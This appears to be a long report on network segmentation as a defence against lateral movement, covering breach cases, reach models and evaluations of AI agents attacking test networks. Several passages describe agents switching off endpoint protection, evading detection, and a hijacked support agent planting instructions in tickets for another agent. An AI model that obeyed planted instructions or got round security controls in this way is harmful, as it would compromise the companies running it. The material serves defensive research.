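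Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack to the second. The intruder first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August. Over the next four days they listed the types of record in the account, counted them and checked how much data the service would let them export. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off all the stolen tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare first heard it was a victim on 23 August, eleven days after the first sign-in.

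Internal segmentation at Cloudflare could not have prevented the theft, but the damage stopped at the Salesforce account, and Cloudflare found no compromise of its own services or infrastructure. The stolen support cases were dangerous because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into requests for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign of misuse, and replaced them all. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins, so a theft of this kind can be the first step in lateral movement elsewhere.

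The tokens' permissions limited what the intruder could reach. Some customers had also linked mailboxes to Drift, and the intruder used stolen tokens to read a very small number of these. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruder could not have opened any other mailbox at the same companies. The Record reports that Okta, which sells sign-in systems, recorded failed attempts to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and was not affected. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application the least access it needs and to restrict the internet addresses it can connect from. Both measures restrict a credential, and a company could adopt them without changing its internal network.

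Segmentation may have mattered more at the supplier. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* quotes a Salesloft statement that Mandiant verified the technical separation between the Drift systems and Salesloft's other products. The separation could be why the thefts went through Drift's connections, but the statement doesn't establish that it stopped the intruder.

### Barriers that held

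In an assessment CISA published in February 2023, a red team got into a large critical infrastructure organisation, moved between several of its sites and reached machines next to its most sensitive business systems. Multi-factor login prompts, which ask for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, kept the team out of one of these systems. The team had a workable plan to get into another but ran out of time. The organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to trigger a response.

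The prompts protected that system after the network had failed to. An AI agent that signs in with a service account has no phone to check for a prompt. The company can exempt the agent, but this also removes the barrier for anyone who hijacks it. Or it can send the prompt to an employee, who might refuse an odd request but has to be available whenever the agent needs to sign in.

In another assessment, published in July 2024, a CISA team took over an entire segment of a US federal agency's network, made up of servers running the Solaris operating system. The team could not get from there into the agency's Windows machines because it had no credentials for them, so it broke into the Windows network separately with a phishing email. It found an administrator's unprotected credentials there, took over the whole Windows network and continued into a partner organisation that the agency trusted.

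The barrier between the two parts worked, but it made little difference to the outcome because CISA's team had another way in. An outsider who hijacks the support agent may have no other foothold, and would then find a barrier between the agent and everything else harder to get around than CISA's team did.

Some of Maersk's systems survived NotPetya by design and others by luck. The malware attacked Windows, so it did not affect the company's Linux machines, mainframes or central storage, and the backups survived. But the index to the backups was on an infected server, and the attack had wiped about 150 domain controllers. Maersk had set these up to restore one another, which didn't work when they went down together. The only intact copy of their data was in a West African office that a power cut had disconnected from the network. Steinberg and colleagues put the office in Ghana, whereas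 Banks says Lagos. Banks estimates that the copy saved as much as four weeks of recovery time. A backup that is always offline gives the same protection.

These barriers were login checks, missing credentials, narrow permissions, a different operating system and a lack of electricity. None was a firewall rule between two segments, but this doesn't show that such rules rarely stop intruders, because case reports, like the response firms' statistics, tend to miss intruders who were stopped early.

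### Breaches that nobody writes up

Public inquiries follow large losses. Congress had reason to investigate Equifax because the breach affected nearly half the US population, but nobody holds hearings about an intrusion that was confined to one web server. Suppose internal barriers stop intruders at 90 of 100 companies. If five of the ten failures lead to a published report, but only one of the 90 successes does, a reader of those six reports would conclude that barriers fail 83 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 10 per cent.

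The Salesloft thefts are a small example of failed defenses being documented in more detail than successful ones. Cloudflare, which lost data, published a detailed timeline, while Okta's successful defense got a sentence or two in a news story about the victims. Bad Rabbit's failure to spread at Maersk is publicly known mainly because Banks gave a talk about the earlier NotPetya attack.

Even serious breaches often get no detailed public account. A reviewer for the security training organisation SANS, who had more than twenty years in the field, called the congressional report on Equifax one of the most detailed accounts of a large breach they had seen. KrebsOnSecurity attributes Target's silence about the lessons of its breach to fear of lawsuits, and Verizon's findings on that breach became public only through a leak.

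CISA's red-team reports avoid part of this problem, because the team starts testing a network before anyone knows how well its barriers will hold. The reports still aren't a random sample, because organisations ask for the tests and CISA chooses which results to publish, presumably preferring those with lessons for others.

Investigators also work backward from the damage to its causes. When they find that a breached company had no internal boundaries, they can reasonably conclude that this helped the intruder, but they seldom examine similar companies that escaped. Many retailers in 2013 may have had networks as open as Target's. If most of them never suffered a serious breach, an open network was a weaker predictor of one than the Target case suggests. Comparing companies with and without internal boundaries would require records of intrusions at both, including intrusions that caused no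 damage.

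## Models and tests of what segmentation achieves

Researchers can model the effect of segmentation by mapping which systems in a network give access to which others, removing some of the connections, and calculating how far an intruder could still get. They use a model because nobody can rerun a real incident, such as the Equifax breach, with the databases isolated from one another.

### How to calculate reach

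The map is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) with one-way arrows (edges) between them. Each machine, account and service is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another only if both the network permits the connection and the second node accepts a credential available at the first.

Reach is the set of nodes that someone can arrive at by following arrows from the starting point, s. A program can find it in rounds, beginning with s alone and adding every node that is one arrow away from the set so far:

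R₀ = {s}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : an arrow runs to v from some node in Rₖ}

The program stops when a round adds nothing new. An intruder can copy a key from one machine and use it on another, so a thorough program also tracks the keys collected so far and adds any new arrows they allow.

### A worked example with 1,000 machines

A hypothetical company has 1,000 machines in 20 segments of 50. Every machine stores the same administrator password, which works on all of them. An outsider hijacks an AI agent on one machine. If the network is open, the agent can reach all 1,000 machines. Blocking every connection between segments limits it to the 50 in its own segment, a reduction of 95 per cent.

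The company then adds a deployment server, which installs software in all 20 segments. The firewalls let the server through for installations only, and machines accept an installation only with the server's key. Every machine may contact the server to fetch updates. The hijacked agent can also order installations because it helps to release software, so it can put a program of its choice on any machine.

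| Set-up | Machines within reach | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | 1,000 | 100% |
| 20 strict segments | 50 | 5% |
| Strict segments, server with a key to all 20 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Strict segments, server with a key to three | 150 | 15% |

One shared service has undone the division completely, although the firewalls still block everything else. Strict segments protected 950 machines. If the server's key is limited to three segments, including the agent's own, 850 of those machines (89 per cent) are protected again. If the agent's segment were not one of the three, the agent would reach 200 machines.

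The other 17 segments still need software. At three segments per key, the company needs seven keys. If it keeps all seven on the same server, anyone who controls that server can again reach all 1,000 machines. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a real example, a tool that scans program code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. The tool's alerts contained credentials for many separate systems, and a colleague of the author called it a "credential watering hole".

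Reach also depends on where the intruder starts. Suppose only ten administrators' machines can give orders to a server with a key to all 20 segments. If those machines are in ten different segments, an intruder who starts in any of those segments can reach the whole network through an administrator's machine. That makes 500 dangerous starting points, and the average reach is 525 machines. If the company moves all ten machines into one segment, without changing the number of segments or keys, only 50 starting points are dangerous and the average reach falls to about 98 machines.

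### Simpler and more complicated measures

A company could skip the graph and just count blocked connections. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes this as a standard score, having found no accepted measure in earlier work. With n machines and E pairs that may connect directly, the score is

S = 1 − E / (n(n − 1)/2)

The 20 strict segments score 95.1 per cent. Adding the deployment server lowers the score to 94.9 per cent but raises the hijacked agent's reach from 50 machines to 1,000. Dube leaves multi-step movement out of the score because he wants a single number that is easy to track. He shows that testing 97 random pairs estimates the score to within ten percentage points, whatever the size of the network. But a sample of that size from the invented company would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including the server.

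The score is still useful for finding connections that nobody needs. Dube tried his method on traffic records from five company networks, the densest in the collection, where between 1.7 and 10.2 per cent of pairs of machines communicated over several days. So companies could probably block most internal connections without much disruption, although a few days of records would miss rare but important uses such as disaster recovery.

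Another weakness of plain reach is that it treats every connection as equally easy to follow. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) gives each type of connection a probability of letting an intruder move on. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells microsegmentation. In their examples, a remote desktop connection gets 0.9 and a database connection 0.2. They multiply the probabilities along a route and combine separate routes with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, the chance that at least one works. For any given map, the result can never exceed plain reach.

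But these probabilities are illustrative, not measured, and the formula assumes that routes succeed or fail independently. If ten routes all depend on one stolen key that has a 30 per cent chance of working, the formula gives a 97 per cent chance of success, but the true chance is 30 per cent. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge the problem of shared credentials. They also put the chance of getting from a workstation to a database through a web server at about 2 per cent, but under their own rule that the first step always succeeds, it would be 20 per cent. Plain reach is a cruder measure, but it doesn't require guessing these probabilities.

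### Credentials in two large organisations

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped the credentials of an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts to study what they call identity snowball attacks. In such an attack, an intruder takes over a machine, uses the identity of whoever has signed in there to take over others, and repeats this on each of those. Their graph has an arrow from each machine to every account that signed in to it during eight and a half days in March 2007. It also has arrows from each account to the machines it could administer, directly or through a group.

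The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had signed in to. An intruder could have reached more than 1,000 others from 981 of them. Even if each sign-in had exposed a credential only for a moment, an intruder at the median starting point could have reached over 700 machines within a day.

Heat-ray is a program that looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would break up the graph. Over ten rounds it proposed 9,000 changes, and Dunagan and colleagues accepted 1,745 that they judged wouldn't stop anybody from working. Some removed administrator rights from very large groups. Others kept powerful accounts from signing in to ordinary machines, or changed scripts that used such an account everywhere. The number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 41 (96 per cent). The whole exercise took less than three hours, but the reduction was only calculated on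 the graph, so that time doesn't include making the changes.

Simple rules did much worse. Confining the most exposed powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776 dangerous starting points, and adding a similar rule for groups still left more than 240. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019), which models stolen credentials as a contagion, suggests why. The machines that spread access furthest often look unremarkable individually, and are dangerous because of how they connect to others. An administrator who reviews an AI agent's permissions one at a time could easily miss this danger.

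The Heat-ray map leaves out firewalls, so its arrows show only where credentials would let an attacker go, not whether the network would allow the connection. In 2009, the Heat-ray paper reported no known attack that had spread through credentials in this way inside a large company. In 2017, NotPetya used an administrator's credential to spread through Maersk.

In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (2014), Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues found that a small change in credential rules can greatly affect how many computers an intruder could reach. They used sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where around 8,000 users signed in to 10,000 computers on a typical workday. Computers often keep a copy of a credential after a sign-in, and an intruder can steal it. The researchers simulated limiting how many users' credentials each computer could hold,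 and applied the same limit to how many computers could hold each user's credentials. Raising the limit from three to five increased the largest group of computers linked by shared credentials from 26 to 1,476.

A simplified random model accounts for the jump. Suppose each of n computers holds the credentials of d users, picked at random from m. An intruder who arrives at a computer with one credential finds d − 1 new ones there, and each opens about dn/m other computers. Each computer therefore leads to about d(d − 1)n/m more. The intrusion soon stops spreading if this number is below 1, but can reach much of the network if it is above 1. For 1,000 busy computers and 10,000 users, the number is 0.6 when d is three, 1.2 when d is four and 2 when d is five.

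A company would struggle to enforce both limits. When the researchers limited only the computers, the largest group grew without a sharp jump, and keeping it below a tenth of its full size took a limit of two, which they thought impractical. This is because a few accounts sign in to a great many machines. Hagberg and colleagues note that such accounts often belong to automated services. An AI agent's service account could easily become another. The researchers also removed all sign-ins to the Active Directory servers, because every account contacts them constantly, so the group of 26 leaves out the most important shared service.

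### Microsegmentation at a university and a care provider

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest real counterpart to the 1,000-machine example. It compares two networks under microsegmentation, a university's with 300 machines and a care organisation's with 238, with the same networks left fully open. One of the paper's four authors worked for ditno, a microsegmentation company.

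| | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections, open | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, microsegmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in permitted connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in reach over any number of steps | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation removed about 95 per cent of the direct connections in both networks but reduced reach by far less. Basta and colleagues attribute the university's smaller improvement to its larger number of management services, such as Active Directory and the backup system, which connect to many machines. Their overall claim of a 60 to 90 per cent improvement is based on other measures, such as the number of connections and attack paths.

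These reach figures ignore credentials. They count a machine as reachable if any chain of permitted connections leads to it, even if the intruder couldn't sign in at some step. Real intruders would therefore reach less of both the open and the divided network, but the figures can't show in which one their reach would fall more. Dividing the network also lengthened the average path from one step to slightly more than two, which gives defenders another chance to refuse or notice the intruder.

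For the university, the researchers also combined the firewall rules with a scan for known software flaws to estimate how likely an intruder was to take over each machine. Microsegmentation improved these estimates by an average of 20 per cent because it made the flaws harder to reach, though it did not repair any of them.

### Attack tests

In 2020, Bishop Fox, a company that tests security by attacking its clients' systems, measured how long its staff took to reach a target in an artificial network. Illumio, which sells microsegmentation, commissioned the test. Compared with an open network, reaching the target took 450 per cent longer under one policy and 950 per cent longer under a stricter one. Illumio (2020) advertised a slowdown of up to 22 times, the result for the largest network, which had 1,000 machines or applications.

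The testers attacked the open network twice so that unfamiliarity with the set-up would not distort the comparison. Bishop Fox reports that Illumio changed the permitted connections at random after each test, so the testers had to find the route to the target again every time. A company's own AI agent may use the permitted route every day, in which case the time an intruder spends searching would be a poor guide to how long a hijacked agent needs.

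The security training organisation SANS published a laboratory study without this kind of commercial sponsor. The study compared an open Windows network with two divided ones. The first allowed only the connections that services needed, and the second also restricted administrators' routes by identity and role. The study reports that dividing the network materially reduced internal reach, with a manageable loss of performance. Restricting administrators' routes seems particularly worthwhile because management services kept most of the university's network connected.

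### How many companies have finished

Surveys show that few companies have finished segmenting their networks, but the figures vary widely. In Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025), more than 90 per cent of organisations used some form of segmentation and about 35 per cent had implemented microsegmentation. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) repeats a finding from the previous year that 33 per cent had fully implemented both broad segmentation and microsegmentation, although 79 per cent called segmentation a top priority. Zero Networks puts the share of organisations that microsegment their networks at 5 per cent.

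Much of this variation probably comes from the wording of the questions. For example, Elisity commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 352 security decision-makers at US healthcare and manufacturing organisations. According to Digital IT News' *Microsegmentation Report*, 99 per cent of the organisations were implementing or planning microsegmentation, but only 9 per cent had protected more than 80 per cent of their critical systems. Elisity reports that 24 per cent had implemented it for critical applications and systems.

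All four sponsors sell segmentation products and benefit if companies think most others are behind on segmentation. But Bishop Fox, which does penetration testing, also says it could report a lack of segmentation in 90 per cent of its tests. This is compatible with Akamai's finding that over 90 per cent of organisations have some segmentation, since a company that separates only its guest wifi from its offices could count in both figures.

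Cisco also found that organisations with full segmentation took an average of 20 days to contain and recover from a breach, compared with 29 days for the rest. Organisations that complete segmentation probably also have more money and better security staff, so segmentation may explain only part of the nine-day difference.

An unfinished segmentation project can still greatly reduce an intruder's reach. Suppose the invented company has isolated ten of its 20 segments, left the other ten open to each other, and has no deployment server. An intruder who starts in the open half reaches 500 machines, and one who starts in an isolated segment reaches 50. The average is 275, which is 72.5 per cent below the original 1,000. Isolating half the segments therefore gives about three quarters of the benefit of isolating them all.

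Many projects stall anyway. Forrester (2026), a research firm, relays a joke among security leaders that starting a microsegmentation project is a great way to get fired. Cisco surveyed 400 failed projects and sorted the failures into four patterns, but a sample of only failures can't show how often projects fail.

### What CISA advises

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) recommends segmenting a network one part at a time. An organisation picks a group of systems, finds out what they depend on, chooses rules for them and then enforces those rules. CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, so that a forgotten dependency doesn't stop anyone's work. Small segments restrict movement more but are harder to create and maintain. Some older machines can't run the necessary software, so the organisation has to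 use the surrounding network to restrict them.

According to CISA, an organisation can draw up its first list of dependencies by watching traffic and should then check that the list is complete. With AI agents, it also needs to check for connections that should not be on the list. If an agent has used a key with broad access to read from thirty systems when its job requires four, rules based on its traffic will permit all thirty.

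CISA also wants access decisions to consider more than network location, such as who is asking, from which device and at what time. These checks would stop someone using a stolen key from an unknown laptop abroad, but would rarely stop a hijacked agent working from its usual machine.

CISA cautions that microsegmentation doesn't replace other defences. It advises organisations to work out how an intruder could bypass each barrier, and to monitor any bypass they can't block. The guidance covers planning and gives no figures for how much an organisation should expect microsegmentation to reduce an intruder's reach. CISA said a technical guide would follow.

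### What the models omit

An intruder who knows of an unpatched flaw may not need a credential, so the map omits some of the moves possible in a real network. Strict segments still help if the flaw is in ordinary machines. In the invented company, an intruder who can break into any ordinary machine he can connect to gets no further than the 50 in his segment. But all 1,000 machines are allowed to contact the deployment server to fetch updates. If the flaw is in that server, an intruder on any of them could take it over, and letting only a few machines order installations would no longer protect the network.

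Records of permissions can also be wrong. Dunagan and colleagues list several possible errors in their own data. Their systems checked administrator rights only periodically, group memberships could change between checks, and a clock error could link a sign-in to the wrong machine. One missing arrow inside an open segment makes little difference, because the intruder has other routes. But a forgotten rule that joins two strict segments increases the intruder's reach from 50 machines to 100.

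Stores of credentials are hard to map even when the records are accurate. SpecterOps reached its objective with only one type of credential from the scanner's alerts, but the alerts contained many types, and future alerts could contain more. A map would exaggerate the danger if it had arrows to every system whose credentials might ever appear in the alerts, but it could soon be out of date if it had only today's arrows.

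AI agents need their own nodes on the map because they can give users access that those users lack themselves, as the coding assistant that runs on company-wide credentials can. A healthcare governance specialist quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worries about patient records leaking this way. A map that lists only each person's own permissions would omit these routes.

Even a map that includes agents won't show instructions that travel inside permitted data. Suppose the hijacked agent has no access to the deployment server but can write to a ticket system, and an agent in another segment reads the tickets. On the map, the hijacked agent can reach 50 machines plus the ticket system. If the second agent obeys a planted ticket, the outsider can also use whatever that agent can reach, which brings the total to 100 machines. If the second agent releases software, the total is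 1,000.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a second graph for this, with links between agents that influence each other through shared resources or messages. It argues that least privilege remains necessary but doesn't by itself capture what a group of interacting agents can do. It treats a dangerous combination on the graph as a reason for human review, since a link does not prove that an attack would work. Some agents will ignore the planted text, so counting every link gives an upper limit on reach, while leaving the links out assumes that every agent will ignore it.

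## Experiments with AI agents in test networks

A map of a network shows how far an intruder could get if every step worked. Researchers test whether AI agents can carry out those steps by putting an agent in a cyber range, telling it to attack, and recording how far it gets. Agents running models from 2024 and 2025 did badly and often failed to get beyond the first machine. In late 2026, two OpenAI models took over a well-defended test network in every run that finished.

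### Five Windows machines on one network

Several research groups have used the same public test network, Game of Active Directory, which consists of five Windows machines. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) explain how to repeat their experiments there with Cochise, a program that has one language model plan an attack and another carry it out. The agent starts on an attack machine inside the network, as if an intruder had already got past the company's outer defences. The five targets are in the same address range as that machine, so the agent has no internal boundary to cross.

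Happe and Cito tested five combinations of models and ran each one six times, for up to two hours per run. They measured success by the number of user accounts the agent fully took over. Runs in which OpenAI's o1 did the planning and GPT-4o carried out the plan cost an average of $23.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Cochise and four similar programs on the same network, but counted the machines they took over instead of accounts. With GPT-4o, Cochise took over one of the five machines and the other programs took over none. With the newer GPT-5, Cochise took over two and each of the others took over one. These are the best results from three attempts, so a typical attempt was probably worse.

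The researchers then built their own program, PentestGPT v2, which took over four of the five. It estimates how difficult each line of attack will be, abandons the unpromising ones, and keeps its notes outside the model's working memory. Deng and colleagues tested it with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Networks with internal boundaries

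In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) studied lateral movement by an AI agent in a Windows network divided into segments, with a separate one for servers. Each machine also ran endpoint security software. In the easier of two scenarios, the agent started on a workstation where an administrator was signed in, and had to read a protected file on another machine. In the harder one, it started with administrator rights on a gateway server and had to reach the domain controller through a second machine.

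The researchers tested five models from late 2025. When an expert supplied the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps of the easier scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. No model completed more than six of the ten steps in the harder one.

Agents without an expert's plan were less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working entirely on its own in the easier scenario, completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself in about 200 minutes but never reached the file. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote out a plan before starting, read the file within 82 minutes. The number of completed tasks is a loose measure because an agent can set itself easy tasks. Mamun and colleagues report only the best of several runs for each combination, so their figures are upper limits.

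The Singapore Armed Forces used a larger network for a cyber defence exercise in 2025. It had 46 machines in four compartments: a buffer zone, an intranet, and separate areas for ordinary users' machines and administrators' machines. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on this network, Cochise and a general coding agent called OpenHands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours.

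Neither agent reached lateral movement. Cochise never got into any machine. OpenHands got into one in all three runs, but it lost its connection eight times in total, and each time it broke in again without making the connection more stable. It also looked for further targets in only one part of the internal network.

In these six runs, neither agent got far enough to test whether the four compartments would have held. The researchers' own system, AEGIS, produced attack paths for the exercise using Kimi K2, a model whose weights are public. But AEGIS had direct access to every machine, which it used to list the installed software and map the permitted connections. A company's own agent may also have some of this information if it can read the IT department's documentation.

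MHBench is an earlier set of tests involving several machines. According to Mamun and colleagues, its developers found that models struggled to write raw commands, so they added software that turns a general intention into working commands. This makes it easier to judge how well a model plans an attack, but it hides the kind of mistakes that held up many agents in the Windows experiment. Tung and colleagues say the software offers only actions prepared by hand.

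*RangeFactory* (2026) deals most directly with segmentation. It describes 1,148 test networks in which an agent has to use machines it has already taken over to reach targets in other segments. Leading agents were much better at taking over an early machine than at continuing through several segments. Some of this gap arises because the risk of failure compounds with each boundary. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of crossing each boundary has only a 33 per cent chance of crossing five in a row.

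### The UK institute's simulated companies

The clearest evidence of a trend comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models on simulated company networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which has a planted route through it and no defenders or defensive software.

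Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed an average of 22 and took over the entire network in three of ten runs. It was still making progress when it reached the institute's limit on computation, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That improvement could be luck, since the later version would do at least this much better in almost one comparison in five even if the two versions were equally capable. But the later version also succeeded in three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

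The institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network has stronger security controls and no planted route, so an agent has to find its own way through.

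AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail some of the time, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

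| Model | Test network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five Windows machines | At most 1 machine taken over |
| GPT-5 | Five Windows machines | At most 2 machines taken over |
| Newer models with PentestGPT v2 | Five Windows machines | 4 machines taken over |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 machines in four compartments | No lateral movement in 6 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps |
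| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Average of 22 steps, 3 of 10 runs completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successful runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that it took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

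The jump from complete failure to complete success may reflect a smaller change in underlying ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and each has to work the first time. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step completes the attack 3 per cent of the time, but one with a 99 per cent chance completes it 72 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, reports a similar contrast in separate tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on individual network attack tasks, not far below GPT-6 Astra's 100 per cent.

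The Zero Energy results make two earlier conclusions about agents' limits look too cautious for the newest models. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) concluded that the leading AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end. Deng and colleagues thought that fully autonomous attack testing was still distant, and that better models alone would not fix agents' planning problems.

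### What stopped the agents

Very few of these experiments record an agent that reached a boundary between segments and could get no further. The five-machine network had no such boundaries, and the agents on the Singapore network stopped before they reached one. In *RangeFactory*, agents did worse when they had to go through more segments, but this also required more steps, so the drop could come from the length of the attack as much as from the boundaries.

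A lack of credentials was a more common obstacle. In one run that Mamun and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never reached its target. It spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials and found none, but carried on as if it had them. It tried an old password on a new machine, and the machine rejected the password.

Missing credentials don't always stop an agent, however. When Claude Opus 4.5 read the protected file in the same experiment, it reached the file without finding the administrator's credentials, which was the only task it failed.

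*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, compared attacks with and without a stolen credential in a test of 18 models. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt when it had an employee's credential. It was also the only model to take over the Windows domain from outside without one. Three other models took full control of a domain, presumably with the credential.

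A hijacked workplace agent starts with a credential, so tests that begin without one probably underestimate how far it could get. The size of the error depends on the credential. An employee's sign-in typically works on many of a company's systems, whereas the glassware firm's support agent might have a key only to the order records.

Many agents also failed through their own mistakes. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts and classed 42 per cent as problems with tools or knowledge, such as writing a command incorrectly. The other 58 per cent were failures of planning or memory. In 18 per cent of all the failures, the agent lost track of something it had found, such as a password. In another 16 per cent, it committed too early to one line of attack. Planning and memory problems caused 79 per cent of failures on the five-machine Windows network, where an attack needs more steps.

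A company can't count on these mistakes for protection, because newer models make fewer of them. Tung and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already keep track of a long search, and attributed its failures to poor judgement about what to try next. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, so it evidently kept track of its work. A firewall rule that blocks a connection stops a capable agent as well as a clumsy one, unless the capable agent finds a flaw in the firewall or a way around it.

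Active defences seldom determined the outcome. In the Windows experiment, the first step of the expert's plan included switching off the endpoint protection on one machine. In one run, the agent needed four attempts to do this, partly because it wrote faulty commands and once because it lacked permission. The protection probably delayed the agent only slightly, though in the easier scenario the agent had an unusually good start because an administrator was signed in to the same machine.

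Avoiding detection is the one ability that has hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent. An agent with a 52 per cent chance of getting past each of five independent detection systems would get past all five about 4 per cent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks may be easier or harder than avoiding a particular company's detection systems. But the contrast with the network attack scores suggests that monitoring has lost less of its value than barriers that only take skill to get through.

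Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although it took over Zero Energy every time. The two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, but its systems may not all be as secure as possible.

### Differences from real networks

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. The Last Ones didn't penalise an agent for actions that would set off alarms. Under these conditions, an agent could set off alarms without anyone responding, so the results can't show whether it would have finished before someone stopped it.

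A company would probably need to react faster to a hijacked agent than to a human intruder. Sophos reports that human intruders go undetected for a median of three days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours is about a fifth of that. If companies noticed such an agent no sooner than they notice people, it would usually have plenty of time. But an agent that tries many things in quick succession may be easier to notice than a patient human intruder. The NCSC expects such attacks would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

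Some newer tests include defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which an attacking agent faces defending agents and has no map of the internal network. Such tests could measure how much a barrier helps by slowing an intruder down. Tests without defenders can't measure this, because an attack that takes 15 hours counts as the same success as one that takes 5.

Another reason for caution is that the designers of most test networks make sure an attack is possible, whereas a real company may have no usable route from a given machine to its payroll. Even an agent with a perfect score on solvable networks would therefore fail at some companies. Zero Energy is better evidence on this point because AISI didn't plant a route and both Astra models still found one. But AISI tested only one such network, so the result doesn't show what share of companies have a similar weakness.

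Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. These differences could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. A large company has more machines for an agent to search, but it also has more forgotten accounts and more employees who might have left a password somewhere.

Because of a mistake in setting up Zero Energy, the agents started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. This put them in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The test is therefore a closer match for a workplace agent, which also starts inside the network, but the mistake matters particularly for judging isolation because a barrier the agents should have faced was at least partly open. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from an existing foothold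 separately in the next version.

Other features of these tests may make agents look weaker than they are. AISI considers its results a minimum and says even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Booz Allen warns that testing a model on its own understates the risk, because much depends on the software around it. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in the original ranking, but that the ranking meant much less once Booz Allen paired the model with additional attack software.

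According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the agency's basic security standards. This seems reasonable, since many companies' networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy. But the agency doesn't take the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

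### Agents that nobody told to attack

In all these experiments, the researchers told the agents to attack. A customer support agent isn't given that goal, so an outsider would first have to get it to accept planted instructions and then keep following them through a long attack. The 100 per cent success rate on Zero Energy is therefore an estimate of what happens after the agent has fully accepted the outsider's goal. If one in ten planted emails achieved that, the chance of a takeover would be at most 10 per cent per email, even if the agent then always succeeded.

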